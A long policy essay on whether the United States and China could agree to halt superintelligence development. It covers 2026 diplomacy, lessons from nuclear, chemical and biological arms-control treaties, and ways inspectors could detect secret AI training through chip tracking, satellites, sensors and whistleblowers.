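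China's public statements are more favourable to international rules. In the *Global Times* article *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with dialogue with the United States as another important pathway. These statements don't commit China to limiting what its companies build. As the state that is behind, China should have more to gain from mutual restraint, but a halt could also freeze it in second place. The *Global Times* had already attacked Amodei's slowdown for that reason.

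### The United Nations and the summits

Other countries have more reason to want limits, since they bear much of the risk and few could win the race. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

AI summits involving the United States and China have produced very general promises. Dawn reported that 86 countries, including both countries, signed a declaration in India in February 2026 that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but contained no concrete commitments to regulate it. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and it has scheduled the second for May 2027 in New York.

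On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that he wants compatible national rules, independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. The newspaper found no evidence that either Washington or Beijing had made a commitment, and noted that both had stayed out of important earlier safety initiatives.

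The organisers did not intend the summit to produce a treaty, and much of its agenda concerned defence. A UN envoy said that rich countries have about 500 teams to respond to AI incidents and poor countries have six, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Guterres proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing declaration named no donors. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments that buy AI systems to have the power to switch them off. These measures could help small states even if the United States and China keep racing to develop AI.

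A framework without the superpowers would do much less to prevent superintelligence. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies in two countries and a few companies. Other states have some influence through their markets. In dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron of France proposes that AI companies be required to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling their products. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. A large enough group of countries could make unsafe products less profitable, but a government that wants superintelligence for its army would have little reason to care about lost sales.

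### As far as the rivalry allows, or a first step?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suggests the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This roughly matches the case in the worked example where neither government signs because each thinks its chances are good enough without an agreement.

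After the Beijing summit in May, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that later talks would limit risks without settling the main conflicts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that the new trade arrangements kept advanced chips, AI and export controls out of the discussion. The two governments have since begun to discuss AI, but the chip restrictions have tightened. Nothing they have announced requires either to give up a capability it has or plans to build.

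People can accept all of this and still see a first step. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising in an assessment published after the May summit.

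The worked example suggests how modest talks could lead to stricter agreements. If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, both governments might raise their estimates of p, and each would know that the other had reason to do the same. A record of honest warnings through the incident channel would increase trust. Governments would also need the domestic reporting systems that Triolo describes if they later agreed on stricter limits.

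These gains would come slowly, and AI may develop faster than trust does. Some of the gains may also be illusory, because a state that planned to cheat would still be willing to discuss risks, since it would lose nothing by talking. If one government hid a serious incident and the other found out, the two would trust each other less than they did before the channel opened.

So far the pessimists have the better evidence, because the two governments have agreed only to things that require little of them. An agreement to let outsiders test each country's models before release would be a much stronger sign of progress. A worse accident than the attack on Hugging Face might change both governments' view of the danger faster than any dialogue, but it could just as easily make each blame the other.

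### Working together against terrorists and criminals

The two governments might find it easier to cooperate against misuse by groups that threaten both of them. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent has said that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, as well as AI agents that nobody can control.

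The incentives are better here. Neither country gains if terrorists release a virus that spreads around the world, so neither has anything to gain by breaking the agreement. A state that cooperates alone also loses little. If the United States shares a warning about a dangerous pathogen and China never shares one in return, the United States is worse off than if both had cooperated, but China has not gained a decisive advantage over it. The partners therefore need much less verification than they would for a halt to AI development.

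This works better for biological attacks than for computer crime. An infectious disease can reach both countries, while a hacker can choose to attack only one. A government may tolerate criminals who mostly harm its rival, and its own intelligence services may want to use the software flaws it would have to report. Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks shows that the two countries already blame each other for some misuse. Triolo also warns that an incident channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

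Cooperation is even harder when it means restricting open-weight models or access to private ones, because each government would worry about losing business to the other's companies. The two countries could more easily agree on outbreak warnings and screening of DNA orders, which reduce the danger without limiting either country's AI industry.

Katzke and Futerman likewise propose separate agreements on AI that could develop new biological weapons, because they think a treaty covering all AI would fail. Such agreements could go ahead without resolving the larger dispute. They would mostly strengthen defence, and the United States and China could sign them while continuing to race towards superintelligence.

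## What past arms control treaties show about compliance

Compliance with arms control treaties has varied widely. Much of the variation depends on what a treaty banned and how easily rivals could check compliance. Supporters of a ban on dangerous AI can therefore find good examples in the treaties that limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sceptics can find good examples of states that broke them.

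### Why states rarely agree to limit arms

An arms race is expensive for everyone in it, so rivals should often be able to agree on limits and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they seldom do because the inspections that would reassure each side that the other isn't secretly cheating can also make the inspected state easier to attack. A visit that would uncover a hidden missile, for example, may also show the visitors how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

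Their model shows how much is enough. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the agreement that the cheater would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

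Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If cheating has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period, a 16 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the chance of detection has to be 44 per cent. If any inspections good enough to catch more than 30 per cent of attempts would also leave the inspected state open to attack, the two sides can agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

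States can avoid this problem if they can watch each other from outside. The great naval powers limited their large warships in treaties of 1922 and 1930. These treaties had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it under construction. The same powers discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but those limits would have required inspectors, because a factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, while competition in other arms continued.

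Coe and Vaynman also test the theory on Iraq and the Cold War. Together their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off is common. The theory is better at explaining why states refuse an agreement than why they sign one they intend to break.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. Britain's draft included on-site checks and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including factories that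 together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

The US government publicly questioned Soviet compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, but the US and Britain did not jointly demand an end to the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1990, after the director of a major Soviet laboratory had defected. Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times over the next year or so, without success. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Talks about access ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

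The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It also says that China, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, had one until at least the late 1980s and has never disclosed it. These are a rival government's judgements, but Soviet documents confirm that the Soviet Union violated the convention.

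Outsiders had little chance of checking compliance with this ban, because microbes are tiny and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. By Coe and Vaynman's standard, the convention was never a working agreement between the superpowers, because the United States had already decided to give up its weapons and the Soviet Union gave up nothing. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, which shows that even a large secret project can last for many years. A promise to stop AI development would deserve equally little trust if it came without inspections.

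The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They verified that the United States destroyed the last of its declared stocks in July 2023. By then, governments had destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents worldwide.

Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). The State Department concluded in 2022 that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their commitments (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Inspectors have been much more successful with the weapons that governments declared than with those they hid.

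Most governments had little reason to cheat, since chemical weapons are generally thought to have little military use. The main resistance to inspections came from chemical companies that wanted to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would have the same worry. The system depends on steady funding. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has stopped paying for work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

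### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons came in 1946, when only the United States had them. Under the Baruch Plan, an American proposal, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work and inspected the rest. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

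Coe and Vaynman's trade-off affected both sides. Foreign inspectors would have entered the Soviet Union, a closed country that was secretly building a bomb. American officials had similar worries. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also expose more American secrets. The plan also required the Soviet Union to stop while the United States still had its weapons. If both countries halted AI development at the same time, they would avoid part of this problem, but the country ahead would keep its lead.

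The less ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Washington Free Beacon considers the treaty's record the main argument against a similar treaty for AI, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since. But three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty came into force. North Korea did join, and was already breaking the treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

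South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia during the 1990s. But the treaty isn't the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon argues that American promises of protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building bombs. That is plausible, and nobody has offered AI developers anything comparable.

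Many states accepted nuclear inspections because they revealed little else of military importance. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that a civilian nuclear plant has few connections with a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw that inspections could make an attack less likely by convincing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

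Enforcement has sometimes led to war. Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Inspections can therefore fail either because a state hides its weapons successfully or because it has none but cannot safely prove it.

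Iran raised a similar problem. Under an earlier nuclear deal, inspectors could closely monitor its reactors and enrichment plants, but not the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman point out that access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities anyway. Iraq and Iran were far weaker than the countries that attacked them, so neither case shows how anyone could enforce an AI treaty against the United States or China.

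### Limits on missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a proposed missile freeze in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because it covered small missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. American negotiators first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but later realised that the United States could not safely accept its own proposal. The final inspections were narrower. For example, American planners devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were using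 secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that rival great powers will accept intrusive inspections and give up weapons they value. But the inspections ended after a fixed period, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. In 2021 the US government certified that Russia was complying, the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia blocked inspections in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, and suspended its participation in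 2023. The United States then stopped sharing data and admitting Russian inspectors, but kept to the limit on warheads.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep observing its limits as long as the United States did. But US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of agreement that would include China, according to RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*. He said Russia had broken the treaty for years and China had increased its arsenal from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

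New START shows that limits between rivals can hold for about a decade, and that a war and the rise of another power can end them. A halt to AI development might have to last much longer, and its end would be more dangerous. When New START expired, each side still had enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to hurry. If an AI halt expired, each side might start training at once for fear that the other already had.

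### Would these states have complied anyway?

A good record of compliance may prove little if governments mostly sign treaties that require what they already plan to do. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty against such weapons. Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments also negotiate to gain an advantage over their rivals, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists as a main aim of arms control, along with disarmament and stability.

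The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states do not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington is reluctant to act against violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Soviet biological programme supports the first claim, and the years of fruitless appeals to Moscow give the second some support. The INF Treaty is the best counterexample to the first claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles they had recently deployed at great expense.

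Cases where states never reached an agreement matter as much as the treaties. Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 technologies, including many that no treaty limits, which makes their study a fairer test than a list of successful treaties. They ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the military and the economy. States have almost never agreed to limit widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons and many space systems. However, Vaynman and Volpe had to use their own judgement to classify each technology.

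If two governments each wanted to stop developing superintelligence but doubted that the other would, a treaty could help by giving each evidence about the other, even if it required only what both already wanted. That states tend to sign treaties they would have followed anyway is therefore a weaker objection to a treaty on superintelligence than it first appears.

### Which conditions AI meets

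The most successful treaties had several of the following advantages. Advanced AI has only some of them.

| Condition that helped | Example | Does advanced AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Chemical weapons | No, unless governments come to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence |
| Visible facilities | Battleships and missile silos | Yes for the largest data centres, but not for research or small training runs |
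| Slow cheating | Battleships | Probably not, since a state that kept enough chips could start training immediately |
| Few other secrets nearby | Civilian nuclear plants | Mostly no, since the same data centres may serve many companies and government agencies |
| Mutual fear | Soviet and American nuclear weapons | Not yet, to judge by what the two governments have said and done |

Mutual fear may be the condition most likely to change. It would also partly offset the high military value of AI, because a government has little use for a weapon it expects to destroy its owner. But fear alone did not produce many agreements during the Cold War. Both superpowers feared nuclear war but still built tens of thousands of warheads because they could not agree on how to check most limits.

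Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will fail even if governments see the benefits. Military systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, and states will not want to show rivals how either works. This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans only military uses. It applies less to a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for.

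Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility in a footnote about the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Cheating would have been much easier to see, but the economic cost would have been enormous. The MIRI draft also gives up some civilian benefits to make violations easier to identify, by banning all training above a fixed amount of compute, whatever its purpose. But inspectors might still learn commercial or military secrets unless they could measure the computing without seeing its content.

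### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

Several AI company leaders have suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons against comparing AI to nuclear technology. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. Second, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, as Kapoor and Narayanan also argue. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones. Third, a country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position at once, whereas better AI usually brings a gradual advantage.

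The article recommends relying instead on standards bodies like those that govern civil aviation and telecommunications. This is sensible for most AI products. But a ban is meant to prevent superintelligence, which the article concedes might give its first owner a sudden and lasting advantage.

Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that nuclear-style inspections are no longer sufficient, because nobody can monitor how terrorists use cheap open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. They propose taxing AI products according to how much they could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and spending the revenue on detection and prevention. Their argument is strong against using inspections to stop misuse. It is weaker against limiting training, since the ceiling in the MIRI draft would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, though it is too late to recall that model.

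Other writers want to keep parts of the nuclear model. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that the differences outweigh the similarities, but point out that both technologies need finite physical inputs. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. They also recommend sharing safety technology with rivals, as the United States shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side would have to trust the other much, because each is safer if its rival's weapons are secure.

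MIRI also uses the comparison only in part. It borrows tools such as export controls, but not the exemption that lets a few states keep the dangerous technology.

Klyman and Piliero mostly favour rules about behaviour over limits on capabilities. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and to give warning of hazardous activities. They suggest governments could similarly warn each other about AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Vaynman and Volpe also think rules about behaviour have better prospects, since a state can often see what its rival does without inspecting the technology behind it. But they acknowledge that under such rules, other states can respond only after a violation has done its damage. States could accept that risk for AI propaganda or most cyberattacks,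 but not for a superintelligence that might leave nobody able to respond.

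## Whether secret AI development could be detected

Under a ban on superintelligence, inspectors would have to catch a violation before it succeeded. Two large studies published in July 2025 examine how they could do this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of device beside the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

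Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give inspectors three tasks: making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, finding the chips that already exist, and checking that nobody misuses the chips at monitored sites. A government can cheat if inspectors fail at any one of these. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at monitored sites but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a government that wants to cheat will build a hidden site, and the chance of catching it is 30 per cent.

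### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors would probably start with the supply chain, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, follow them through testing and packaging, and confirm that they arrive at a monitored data centre. Later they could inspect random samples of chips to check that nobody had moved them.

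This would catch large diversions of new chips, but it would miss chips made before the agreement and might miss small thefts during transport. Secret factories are a lesser worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, or probably in the next few years, because such factories are too large and complex.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could begin counting chips at once if governments let them in. Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal, and the delay before its reply would limit how far away it could be. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key that never leaves it, to prove which chip sent the reply. Anyone who extracted the key could make a smuggled chip appear to be in its approved data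 centre, so this method needs better chip security than exists now.

### Finding data centres from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has used images, building permits and company documents to identify sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government search should find more.

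Electricity records are of limited help in detecting secret AI development. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, and most data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Inspecting every large data centre would therefore mean spending much of the time on ordinary ones and asking for access to some that run governments' classified networks. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, though they want some of both.

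A determined state might also hide a large site underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a site with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The site would release 150 to 200 MW of heat, but a current of about 0.17 metres a second could keep the warming at the surface within natural variation. A listening buoy would need to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the state's own waters, and would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or pumping station.

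An offshore site would be easier to detect during construction than once finished, because building it would require specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, which satellites can follow. Engineers would also have to keep repairing the equipment. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to hide its chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

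### Checking what known chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips and install tamper-evident cameras. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the operator could fool them by leaving extra chips in plain sight among other servers, putting them in a secret room, or moving them during the inspection. Inspectors could respond by comparing the building with its plans and watching everything that leaves, which would require permission more than new technology.

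A chip's location does not show what it is used for, so operators would have to declare how they use their chips. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check these declarations.

- **Security features in the chip** could sign a record of the code and data that the chip used. This gives the clearest view, but it depends on hardware that people may be able to break. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security features. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
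- **Network taps** could copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough version would require new equipment around the chips.
- **Power meters and other sensors** could show roughly how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the declared work was real but explained only part of the activity, the operator would have to account for the rest. A small violation could hide within the error of the measurements.

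All three could reveal commercial or military secrets if the equipment were badly designed, a problem that has prevented many other arms agreements. Baker and colleagues would limit what leaves the trusted computers, ideally to a simple verdict on whether the operator had complied.

None of this equipment is ready for use between hostile states. Baker and colleagues think governments could probably get around it until much more research and testing is done. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years. Until such devices work, inspectors could switch off any chips they cannot check. This is reliable, but people would lose the permitted uses of those chips too.

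### People and intelligence

A large AI project is difficult to keep secret because so many people work on it. The published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could reward people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not easily silence them.

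Interviews could expose people who are hiding secret AI development, if their accounts conflict. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals without the other government's consent. They could tell inspectors about suspicious sites, and the inspectors might have the right to visit at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors such a right, but no government has ever invoked it.

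All these methods exist now, but nobody knows how well they would work. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued in secret for years despite its size, and a secret AI project could be much smaller, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

| Method | What it would catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Large diversions from factories | Older chips and small thefts | Counting and visits could start now; chips that report their location need better security |
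| Satellite images and power records | Sites above about 10 MW | Smaller or well-disguised sites | In use now |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips and secret rooms | Sites that inspectors do not know about | Ready if governments grant access |
| Devices in or beside chips | False declarations about what chips are doing | Small violations, or large ones if someone defeats the device | Mostly still in research |
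| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects with many participants | Small, loyal teams | Could start quickly; reliability unknown |
| Intelligence | Secret purchases, staff and communications | Projects with very good security | In use now; reliability unknown |

### How small a hidden site could be

The MIRI draft forbids training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Teague and colleagues give the combined speed of 2,048 H100s as about 2,026 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. At half that speed, one chip would take about two billion seconds, or 64 years, to reach that limit, and 64 chips would take about a year.

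Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 chips is 1.2 kW per chip, including surrounding equipment. The table applies these numbers to sites of different sizes. It also gives the time for a run a hundred times larger, because developers were already exceeding the forbidden threshold in 2025, and a run that barely crossed it would probably not produce a superintelligence.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
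|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 77 kW | 1 year | 100 years |
| 200 | 240 kW | 17 weeks | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 3.3 weeks | 6.4 years |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 5 days | 67 weeks |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 2 days | 33 weeks |

So a site could break the rule within a year while using less than a hundredth of the power that satellites reliably detect. The 64 chips would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so hardware three years newer than the H100 would need about a quarter of the power for the same work.

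The larger run would be easier to detect, because finishing it in less than a year would require thousands of chips and a site close to the size that satellites can find. If dangerous systems need that much computing, current methods have a reasonable chance of finding a single site that trains one. If 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on chip records and informants.

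Declared data centres could hide small violations too. If the sensors at a site with 10,000 H100s had an error of 5 per cent, an operator could use 300 of the chips (3 per cent) without the sensors revealing it. Those chips would cross the threshold in 11 weeks.

### Chips that already exist

Tracking new chips would not cover the millions already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even when the owner is known, that isn't enough to establish which building the chips are in.

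The search would have to be very thorough. Even if inspectors found 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would still be missing. If those were as fast as H100s, together they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than four months. Most missing chips would probably be scattered among owners who had lost track of them, so the main danger is that one government has deliberately hidden thousands.

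Inspectors would have to do this only once if they tracked every new chip. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may start building them as they come to see AI as decisive. The search would therefore be easier if an agreement were made soon.

### Training spread over many sites

To avoid satellite detection, a state could split a training run among smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100 chips split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect it reliably. Even if the split made training 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford it. Companies have already trained models across multiple data centres, though usually only a few.

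Splitting the work hides buildings better than it hides people or chips. The state would still need all 100,000 chips, and good factory records would show that they were missing. It would also need staff and suppliers at 20 sites, any of whom might talk. This is a strong argument for tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers, and for the MIRI draft's restrictions on research that would make dispersed training easier.

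Detection would be harder if developers learned to train powerful models on large numbers of gaming computers, because inspectors might then have to monitor machines in people's homes. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who assembled that many computers.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Most verification research concerns large training runs on huge amounts of data. Developers can also improve a model afterwards through reinforcement learning, or get better answers from a finished model by spending longer on inference (running the model). The MIRI draft limits the total compute used in training, which would include reinforcement learning, but inspectors would have to recognise it.

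Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

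This would obstruct a huge training run, but it would not enforce the MIRI limit by itself, because one isolated group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about half a year. It may also work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time attempting tasks. Those attempts can look like ordinary use from outside, and they need less communication between groups of chips.

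Inference is harder to control, since a small model can run on a laptop. Scher and Thiergart see promise in keeping a dangerous model's weights inside a few guarded data centres and monitoring every use there. Protecting weights from the best state hackers could take many years, and would come too late for open-weight models.

### Research that needs few chips

Banned research would be the hardest violation to detect. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much work in three days. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice as many chips without monitoring and run jobs ten times as large without permission, so researchers could do much of the banned work within those limits.

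Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a secret project when its researchers tested whether an idea worked at full scale. Many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the research ban, and their usefulness depends on who is breaking it. A known AI company could admit permanent auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had resident federal inspectors since 1978. An AI system could search the company's code for forbidden methods and report only violations. Inspectors could also test the company's models for unexplained improvements. Detecting a secret government project would require informants, intelligence, or sting operations in which an agent offers researchers illegal work. Academics who disagreed with the ban might reveal their work by publishing it.

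The ban could greatly reduce research even if inspectors caught few people. Scher guesses that the threat of prison and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed by the same proportion, the compute limits would stay useful for decades. But Scher calls the figure speculative, and the researchers who continued might be among the most capable.

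AI systems that do research could make secret development harder to detect, since they would replace scientists who might have revealed it. Monitoring these systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would first have to know where the systems were running.

### How much confidence is enough

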